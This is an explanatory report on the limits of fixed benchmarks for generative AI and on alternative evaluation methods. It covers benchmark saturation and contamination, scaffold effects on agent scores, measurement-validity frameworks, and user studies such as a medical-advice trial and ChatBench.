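# Evaluating generative AI beyond fixed benchmarks: user-centred and design-based methods

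## What a benchmark measures and what the alternatives are

Generative AI models produce text, images, computer code and other content in response to a request, or prompt. Developers and researchers mostly use benchmarks to find out what these models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, designed for comparing models. Benchmark scores also matter outside research, including in marketing material, procurement guidelines and public policy debates (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*).

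Benchmarks are popular partly because a program can run them without human participants, which suits an organisation short of time, expertise or money. But they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that NIST, the US standards agency, published in January 2026 with its draft guidance on such tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

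### From a task to a score

The simplest kind of exam item is a multiple-choice question, such as "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? A: oxygen. B: nitrogen. C: argon. D: carbon dioxide. Reply with one letter." The makers of the benchmark write the answer key beforehand, and here it has B. A short program sends the prompt to the model, picks the letter out of the reply and compares it with the key. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The model's accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of items. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an accuracy of 75%.

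Every model gets the same items and is graded against the same key, so a difference between two scores can't be due to easier questions or a more lenient grader. The comparison stops being informative once the best models all score near the top, which researchers call saturation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that multiple choice is popular because it is closed-ended, which makes correctness easy to compute. But a fixed benchmark depends on each item having one acceptable result known in advance.

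Some benchmarks loosen this condition a little. In SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, the model receives a description of a real fault in a software project and writes a repair. A program then runs tests on the repaired code, so differently written repairs can pass. However, *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tests come from the project developers' own change and depend on which functions the developers chose and how other code calls them. A repair that removes the fault by reorganising the code may therefore fail.

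Suppose the owner of a small firm asks for a letter telling a supplier of twenty years that the firm will not renew the contract. The right letter might be brief and formal, it might be warm and give the reasons, or it might leave the reasons for a phone call. A complete answer key would have to include every acceptable letter. The choice depends on who the supplier is, what happened between the two firms last year and whether the owner hopes to do business with the supplier again. The prompt contains little of this, and the owner will work out some of it only after reading a draft and disliking it.

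Older metrics score the letter by counting the words it shares with a single good example, so a good letter in different words scores badly, and one that copies the example and adds an insulting sentence scores well. A request to sketch a game level that teaches the player to jump across gaps raises the same difficulty. A program can check that the player can reach the exit, but somebody has to play the level to find out whether it teaches anything or is fun.

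Writing letters and designing game levels are open-ended tasks, with many acceptable results and no complete answer key. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) discusses a case that seems easier to evaluate, a summary of earlier emails and chats that helps a person write the next message. The summary should cover the important points, be easy to understand and help the person write the reply. A standard benchmark compares it with one reference summary, which an annotator may have written under a generic instruction to be short and pick out what matters. That comparison does not measure whether the reader can now reply. Replacing the metric with a human rater only partly solves the problem, because a rater who does not know when and how the reader will use the summary cannot judge its usefulness either.

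### From a score to a claim

People usually look at a benchmark score to learn about a capability, meaning what a model can do under stated conditions. For example, someone who reads that a model scored 75% on a finance exam may want to know whether it can work out compound interest with a calculator.

Evaluators are often also interested in a construct, the abstract quality that a test is meant to measure. Mathematical reasoning is a construct because examiners cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from answers to problems. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it claims to measure. A reasoning exam has little construct validity if the model's training data included the questions and answers, because the model could then score well from memory alone.

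External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those tested. If a writing assistant helps students with essays in a laboratory, the finding has external validity for offices only to the extent that office workers gain from it too. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result: a test on which an unchanged model scores 75% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday is not very reliable. Generative models make this a live concern, since the same input can lead to different outputs, as Weidinger and colleagues note. (The word has a second use in the field, for a system that performs its function consistently. Here it always refers to the measurement.)

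How much validity a test needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Salaudeen and colleagues consider two claims about the system that does well on Olympiad problems. The first is that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. Its 75% score is decent support for this, because the techniques overlap. The second is that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The score is poor support for that claim, since human reasoning also includes common sense and the ability to adapt, on which the Olympiad provides little evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues sensibly conclude that a benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning may still be good evidence for something narrower.

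The European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and it places heavier legal duties on the developers of those models.

### The model and the system around it

Strictly speaking, the owner of the small firm uses a system rather than a model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for a clear boundary between the two terms. They found little agreement and proposed their own definitions. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for input and output, and the configuration that connects the parts.

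Under this definition, the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's input, is part of the system, not the model. So is a database from which the software fetches documents. A company can change the tone of every letter its assistant writes by editing the system prompt, without changing the model. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes much the same distinction, treating models as components that need something further, such as a user interface, to become systems. Everyday usage is looser, and companies often sell the whole system as a "model".

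The distinction makes a large difference to evaluation scores, most visibly for agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The software that runs the model through these steps is called the scaffold, or harness. Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl collected nine results for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model scored 58.0% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, and 79.8% in another, ForgeCode.

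The scaffold may not account for all of that gap, because different organisations built the agents, and the amount of computation the model is set to spend on an answer can also differ. A scaffold can also do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. Claude Code came last of the nine on Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% with Claude Code and 45.9% with a standardised scaffold, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

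More controlled evidence supports the same conclusion. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks, using matched tool permissions and resource limits. They found that the ranking of the scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how well the ranking of models holds up when the scaffold changes, using an index that is high when different scaffolds put the models in a similar order. The index was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is imprecise (its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.58). Anyone making a claim about a model should therefore test it in several scaffolds, while anyone choosing a product should test the product itself. User studies always test a system, since nobody can use a model's parameters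 directly, so they should report the interface and the instructions along with the model's name.

### Methods that do without an answer key

The other ways of evaluating what a generative model can do all bring people back into the evaluation, at different points. The examples below show how each method could be applied to the letter to the supplier.

In a user experiment, researchers have some people write the letter with the AI system and others without it, or with a different one; the difference in results is the uplift. In an expert review, people with long experience of business correspondence read and judge the letters. In a preference vote, users choose between two letters from different models, and researchers count the choices. In design-based evaluation, researchers build a prototype of a letter-writing tool, try it out with practitioners, and develop the criteria for a good letter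 from that work. In qualitative red teaming, people probe the system in an open-ended way for failures, such as a letter that invents a legal reason for ending the contract, and describe them instead of counting them on a fixed test set. Usage logs record what people type and what the system returns in ordinary use, so an analyst can see how often owners send a draft back for changes. Researchers use surveys to ask many users the same questions, and interviews to let a few explain at length what they did with the draft and why.

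For a long time, few AI evaluations used these methods. Weidinger and colleagues cite figures that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations by December 2023 considered how people and AI interact. The share may well have risen since.

Open-ended work can also be scored by an LLM judge, a language model that rates the outputs of other models in place of a human. The judge receives an output, usually with a description of what to look for, and returns a score or picks the better of two candidates. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), for example, Claude 3.7 scored user interfaces from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed with the choices of human annotators 69.0% of the time. Picking one of two at random would give about 50%, so the judge was informative but hardly a replacement for the annotators. Researchers have developed ways to correct such scores using a smaller set of human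 labels.

### Seven choices in designing an evaluation

The terms "user study" and "benchmark" each cover several decisions that an evaluator could make separately. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) breaks these decisions down into seven dimensions. Before considering them, the evaluator has to choose the concept of interest, such as reasoning ability or stereotyping, and the object of the evaluation, which may be a model, a system or a component. The table applies the seven dimensions to the exam from the start of this section and to an experiment in which business owners write the letter to the supplier.

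| Dimension | Multiple-choice benchmark | User study of letter writing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation setting | Computer lab, no participants | Computer lab, with participants |
| Task type | Multiple-choice questions | Subjective open-ended task |
| Input source | Evaluators, who wrote the items in advance | Participants, in their own words |
| Interaction style | Single turn | Iterative |
| Duration | Single session | Single session, or several over weeks |
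| Metric type | Performance (accuracy) | Relative performance (with AI against without) |
| Scoring method | Automated | Human experts |

The two columns differ in nearly every row, but an evaluator can change some settings without changing the others. For example, human experts can mark answers to a fixed list of prompts, and a program can score part of what participants produce.

Interaction style needs particular care. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) describes response-centred benchmarks as relying on fixed inputs, isolated outputs and judgments of a single response, whereas the owner of the firm will ask for a draft, object to the second paragraph and ask again. A laboratory study can also miss this back-and-forth. In one case in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026), participants were limited to three iterations of their prompts or sketches, and the limit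 affected how they approached the task.

Dow and colleagues applied the scheme to three real evaluations of whether generative AI could help someone create a biological threat. RAND and OpenAI both recruited human subjects, had them hold multi-turn conversations with an AI system, and compared them with subjects who had only the internet. RAND's study ran over a longer period than OpenAI's, which took place in a single sitting. At Google DeepMind, evaluators worked with experts to write adversarial prompts, sent each one to the model once, and counted how often the output was problematic. Human experts did the scoring in all three evaluations. The RAND and OpenAI designs more closely match the concern that prompted such work, which is that AI makes it easier for people to mount attacks they otherwise could not. Google DeepMind's design measures the model more directly, without noise from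 differences between human subjects.

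## Why fixed benchmarks fall short on open-ended work

A better benchmark can correct faults of construction, such as a wrong answer key, too few questions, or questions that a model already saw in training. Other faults arise because every benchmark, by definition, sets the tasks and the scoring rule before anyone uses the system. Arguments about benchmarks often confuse the two, so critics treat a sloppy test as proof that testing is hopeless, and defenders expect a more careful test to solve every problem.

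### How benchmarks wear out

Saturation is the easiest fault to measure. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied it in 60 text-based benchmarks, found mostly through developers' evaluation reports and highly cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores cluster well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models may spread them out again.

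To calculate their index, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance, and call the result R. The index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. If the best model scores 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 80%, their formula gives a standard error of 5 points, so R is 2 and the index is about 0.02. If the fifth-best model scores 88% instead, the index is about 0.8, which counts as high saturation because it is at least 0.7.

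That second result depends on a debatable choice. With 10,000 questions, a gap of two points would be far too large to attribute to chance under the textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues put the square root of the number of questions into the formula, so 10,000 counts as 100, because otherwise a few very large benchmarks would look unsaturated just because of their size. When they used the full number instead, the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The headline finding that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation is therefore less robust than the comparisons between benchmarks.

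The researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark to see which were associated with saturation. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent relationship with it. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this difference could be due to chance. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Hiding the test data made no visible difference, perhaps because developers can prepare a model for a type of question without seeing the questions themselves. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that hiding the data doesn't help.

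Having models write out their answers instead of choosing from a list did not help either. Akhtar and colleagues call benchmarks with written answers open-ended, but they use the word only for the format of the answer, so a sum with one correct result counts as open-ended if the model has to write the result down. The comparison therefore has little bearing on tasks like the letter to the supplier, which have no complete answer key in any format.

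Saturation can also be good news. If a benchmark is a valid test of a skill and the best models all score near the top, the most likely explanation is that they have the skill.

### The two retirements of a programming benchmark

SWE-bench tests repairs to real software. In August 2024, OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original, leaving a set of 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

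First, many of the tests turned out to be faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. One description, for instance, covers a single fault in a mathematics library, while its tests cover three.

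By these figures, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model working only from the descriptions had very little left to gain.

The second reason is contamination, meaning the models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. It then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for material they had memorised. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair, or details of the problem text, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code.

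The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, a model that reasons from the description has almost no chance of passing, while one that has memorized the original fix can pass easily. So near the top of the ranking, a higher score could simply mean that a model has memorized more of the test.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, engineers found 249, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at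 least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those have tests that check too little to reject an incomplete fix.

OpenAI sells models that compete on these rankings, which is a reason to read its audits with care, but the specific faults it names are in public code, where anyone can check them. Its explanation of the faults is also convincing: project developers often write their tests after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to make them fair to someone who has read only the description. OpenAI proposes that experienced engineers write tasks specifically for testing models. This should prevent unfair tests and, as long as the tasks stay out of training data, leaked answers. Passing the tests still wouldn't show that a project would want the code, since maintainers reject some repairs that pass every test.

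### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, which is a poor guide to whether it would be right again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested how reliably models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times.

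The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same models averaged 86% under a stricter measure, in which a model passes a family of four prompts only if it is right in all 16 runs, four per prompt.

Part of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct runs in a row. A model that made random errors in 2.2% of its runs would manage this only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had that error rate but scored 92.4% on the strict measure, because most of its errors fell on a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes. The inconsistent failures are probably more troublesome in practice, since a user can learn to avoid a task that always fails.

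These figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because a prompt entered the benchmark only if at least one model on a trial panel had got it wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Human raters who tried one prompt from each family were right 90.8% of the time, lower than the best models' score on a single try. No rater answered the same prompt repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

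Humanity's First Exam is itself a fixed benchmark, so better benchmarks can expose inconsistency. Evaluators need only repeat and reword the questions, which takes more computation. But the strict measure needs an answer key, so it could not score sixteen different letters to the supplier that were all good.

### Sound rankings from unsound scores

Moritz Hardt is a computer scientist who has written a book on the science of benchmarks. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he agrees with all the usual complaints about gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". But he thinks the critics have not explained why benchmarks worked so well for so long. His main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Quanta Magazine's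 *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that a neural network beat other programs at classifying these pictures in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning.

Hardt answers that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores do not. Researchers tested this by building ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that is similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Sanmi Koyejo, who directs a research group at Stanford, cites a related result from 2019, when other researchers collected new test images for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed.

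Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can work as a compass, showing developers which of two models is better, without being a certificate that either is good enough to use. A research team choosing between two training methods needs only the compass. But the owner of the small firm, deciding whether to send out the assistant's letters without rereading them, needs to know how good the letters are, which a ranking doesn't show.

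Even benchmark rankings are less dependable for language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training included similar questions. Hardt proposes training every model briefly on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all are equally prepared. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) provides some evidence that this works. It compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics word problems. The rankings differed substantially when the models took the tests directly and agreed much better after each model had been adapted to the task. The paper's version of the method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and needs no separate training data.

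Whether it is fair to give models equal practice before a test depends on the purpose of the comparison. It makes sense for a researcher who wants to know which model is fundamentally stronger. But a customer uses the model as it comes, so any extra preparation it has had is a real advantage, whatever its origin. Outsiders also cannot retrain many commercial models, because the companies do not release the parameters.

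Hardt sees two further problems that are harder to fix. First, many benchmarks now combine scores on dozens of tasks into one ranking. As with combining votes in an election, adding a few weak models can change which strong model comes first. Second, models are becoming better than the people who judge them. LLM judges are an obvious substitute, but they favour their own outputs. Human labels can help correct the judges, but Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels. That is a serious limit for open-ended work, where the alternative to an LLM judge is usually expensive human judgement.

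### What benchmarks claim to measure

A benchmark may rank models dependably, but its makers are often vague about what it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading research conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways.

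The benchmarks' tasks and scoring rules had little in common with open-ended work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Scoring relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer in 81.3% of them, and entirely on it in 40.7%. Human ratings contributed to the scoring in 13.0% and were the only method in 1.8%. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

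These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. Still, the exact-match figure is so high that even sizeable errors would not change the conclusion.

Bean and colleagues give eight recommendations, most of which a careful benchmark maker could follow immediately, including defining the phenomenon, choosing a representative sample of tasks, checking for contamination, reporting uncertainty and studying the errors. One of their examples shows why sampling matters. If a benchmark takes its questions from an examination that forbids calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score won't predict how well the model handles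 harder ones. They also judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a test of school mathematics. The problem arises when people treat its scores as a measure of general logical reasoning.

### From "helpful" to a number

The hard part of measuring helpfulness or creativity is defining it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that political scientists have measured concepts such as democracy and ideology for decades, although people disagree about what the words mean. Their four-level framework comes from that work.

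Measurement starts with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word. Evaluators then narrow this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition of what they will observe and how they will combine the observations. Next they build an instrument, such as instructions for annotators together with a scoring rule. Finally they apply the instrument to a sample of outputs to obtain measurements. In Wallach and colleagues' example of text that demeans social groups, the systematised concept covers particular groups and patterns of language, such as comparing people to animals, and the measurement is a count of those patterns in the system's outputs.

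The table below applies the framework to the helpfulness of a letter-writing assistant, with two different definitions and invented results.

| Level | Helpfulness as a quality of the draft | Helpfulness as a benefit to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "helpful" | Everything people mean by "helpful" |
| Systematised concept | The draft does what the request asked, is polite and contains no invented facts | The owner sends a letter they are happy with, after less work than without the assistant |
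| Instrument | Trained annotators give each draft one point for each of the three qualities | Owners write letters with and without the assistant; researchers time them and ask a week later if they would send the same letter again |
| Measurement | An average of 2.6 points out of 3 | 14 minutes saved, with no change in satisfaction |

Both definitions are reasonable. The first allows a fixed benchmark of sorts, with a set list of requests and a set scoring rule, and an LLM judge could perhaps replace the annotators. The second rules out a fixed benchmark, because there is nothing to measure until an owner writes a letter. Data cannot show which definition is correct. For this reason, Wallach and colleagues want to debate definitions separately from measurement instruments, so that users and other affected people can help choose a definition without having to understand the instruments. Most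 benchmarks leave the definition implicit in the scoring code, which few of these people will ever read.

The framework also includes ways to check an existing instrument. One is predictive validity, which here would mean testing whether drafts with more points save owners more time. If they do, evaluators can replace the test in the second column with the one in the first, which is easier to run. But they have to run the second-column test first, and repeat it whenever the assistant or its users change enough to cast doubt on the link.

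*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) adds that evaluators have to be just as explicit about contexts and metrics. For the assistant, this means deciding which firms and kinds of letter the result should cover, and whether the average letter matters more than the worst one. The average could be 2.6 points even if one letter in fifty contained a made-up debt.

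### What a fixed test leaves out

The second column of the table is close to what Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) call utility in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*. Utility is the change in what a person can do because they used the system, defined as capability after use minus capability before. They list the indicators of capability separately, such as decision quality and the ability to work unaided, because a single total could hide a loss in one of them.

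"Before" can mean two things in this definition. Comparing letters the owner writes with the assistant to letters they write without it during the same period shows how much it helps immediately. Comparing the owner's unaided letters after a year of use with those from before they had the assistant shows its lasting effect, which could be negative if they have fallen out of practice. An assistant could easily do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

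Mondal and Bhardwaj support their argument with 28 cases from fields such as education, healthcare and software, in which good results on standard measures accompanied poor results in use. They sort the failures into three groups. In "proxy displacement", evaluators treat a convenient metric as the quality they care about. In "temporal collapse", evaluators mistake good performance with the AI's help for lasting skill. In "distributional concealment", a good average hides poor results for particular groups of people. The cases illustrate these failures but cannot show how common they are. Some do not involve generative AI, including one of the most striking, a hospital warning system that missed 67% of sepsis cases.

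Better benchmarks can report results for each group separately instead of only an overall average, and they can replace some bad proxies with better ones. They can't tell us much about whether people gain or lose lasting skill from using a system, because a fixed test of outputs doesn't involve any users.

The back-and-forth of ordinary use causes a similar difficulty. The owner's second message depends on the first draft, and a different model would have produced a different draft, which would have led the owner to reply differently. A benchmark can include follow-up messages, but if they are fixed, its makers have to write them before seeing the draft that each message responds to.

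Mondal and Bhardwaj propose simulated users as a partial solution to this problem, along with automatic metrics fitted to particular users and goals. A simulated owner can at least react to the draft it receives. Researchers can find out whether it reacts as real owners would only by studying real owners, and there is reason to doubt that it does, since models working alone can score far higher than people working with them.

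Evidence from use can also improve fixed tests. Weidinger and colleagues imagine developers who monitor a deployed system and learn that its code runs correctly but that users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. A benchmark that only ran the code would not detect this problem, so the developers could add a test of how easy the code is to read.

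## Experiments in which people answer questions with a model

Researchers can measure how much a user changes the result by giving the same questions to a model alone and to people using it. The AI-alone score is the model's result when it receives the whole task directly, as in an ordinary benchmark. The user-AI score is the result people get on the same task with the model. Many experiments also test people without the model, because a user-AI score far below the AI-alone score can still be higher than the score people get by themselves.

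### Medical advice for 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed which of five options was best for each: self-care at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

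The scenarios also describe the patient's daily life and medical history, much of which is irrelevant to the problem. Participants therefore had to decide what was worth telling the chatbot, as a real patient would.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each person worked on up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was in the answer key.

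| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

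GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the full text of a scenario, but only 65.7% of the time in conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues report that, in all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers contained a relevant condition. When GPT-4o did mention one, users therefore left it out of their answer nearly half the time or more.

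The users had some excuse, because the good suggestions came mixed with bad ones. The three models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The scoring probably exaggerates the total loss of accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and wrong guesses were not penalised, so longer lists were more likely to succeed. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose exactly one. On this measure, GPT-4o alone was right 64.7% of the time, while its users were right less than 44.2% of the time. For Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users could be due to chance.

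The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, about 47% of the control group's would be. None of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing a course of action. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Afterwards, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions, although they had done no better. A developer who only asked users for their opinion would have formed a favourable impression.

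### What the conversations looked like

The researchers read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these users added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One user whose scenario described gallstones did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

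The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended that someone in Britain call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

In the most alarming example, two users with the same scenario, a haemorrhage on the surface of the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency, but the model responded reasonably to that detail. However, it should have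 asked the first user whether the headache had come on suddenly, as a doctor would have done.

Reading 30 of the 1,800 conversations is enough to discover kinds of failure but gives only a rough idea of how common each one is. If 16 of 30 opening messages were incomplete, the share among all conversations could plausibly be from a little over a third to about 70%. The reading is still the most useful part of the study for a developer because it suggests specific changes. The model could ask more questions before it gives advice and make clear which of its suggestions matters most.

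An ordinary benchmark would not have predicted these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with users' scores on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

### Turning a benchmark into conversations

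The medical study compares exam questions with rather different tasks. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) removed that difference by using the same questions throughout. After discarding questions with errors, the researchers had people use a chatbot to answer 396 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The questions came from three levels of mathematics, conceptual physics and moral scenarios.

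Their main study had 650 participants, each of whom answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. Roughly half could use the chatbot immediately (the "direct-to-AI" condition), while the others first had to attempt each question themselves ("answer-first"). Answering first shows how the same person's answer changes with help, but it may also change how they use the chatbot.

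The researchers also tested the models alone in two main ways. In the usual "letter-only" format, the model sees a few solved examples and must reply with just A, B, C or D, which leaves no room to work through a calculation. In the "free-text" format, the model receives the question and the four options without further instructions and can reply in any form. GPT-4o then extracts the answer.

Letter-only scores differed from user-AI scores by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten combinations of model and subject. The difference fell to 10 points when models answered in free text. About half of the discrepancy in this experiment therefore came from an artificial answer format, which benchmark makers can change without recruiting participants. The remaining 10 points are better evidence of how users raise or lower scores.

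Averages for whole subjects also hide a lot of variation between questions. The correlation between free-text accuracy and user-AI accuracy on individual questions was only 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. Some of this weakness arose because few people answered each question. But Chang and colleagues calculated that if users were as accurate as the model on each question, the same small samples would still give a correlation of at least 0.88.

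The gap between the models was also smaller when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by an average of 25 points when the models answered alone in free text, but by 9 points with users in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. A 25-point gap and a 5-point gap could easily lead a company to different decisions about whether to pay for a large model or run a small one on its customers' phones.

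Part of the explanation is that only 34% of conversations followed the benchmark's pattern, in which the user enters the question almost word for word, the model answers and the user submits that answer. Leaving out part of a question can change it. For example, one question asks which of four numbers does not equal 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. If the user leaves out the four numbers, the question has infinitely many correct answers.

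Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user submitted a wrong answer although GPT-4o, working alone, had got the question right in all 50 attempts. The model gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Users therefore sometimes ignored a correct answer, but more often they never received one. In the medical study, by contrast, at least as much accuracy was lost after the model had named a relevant condition as before.

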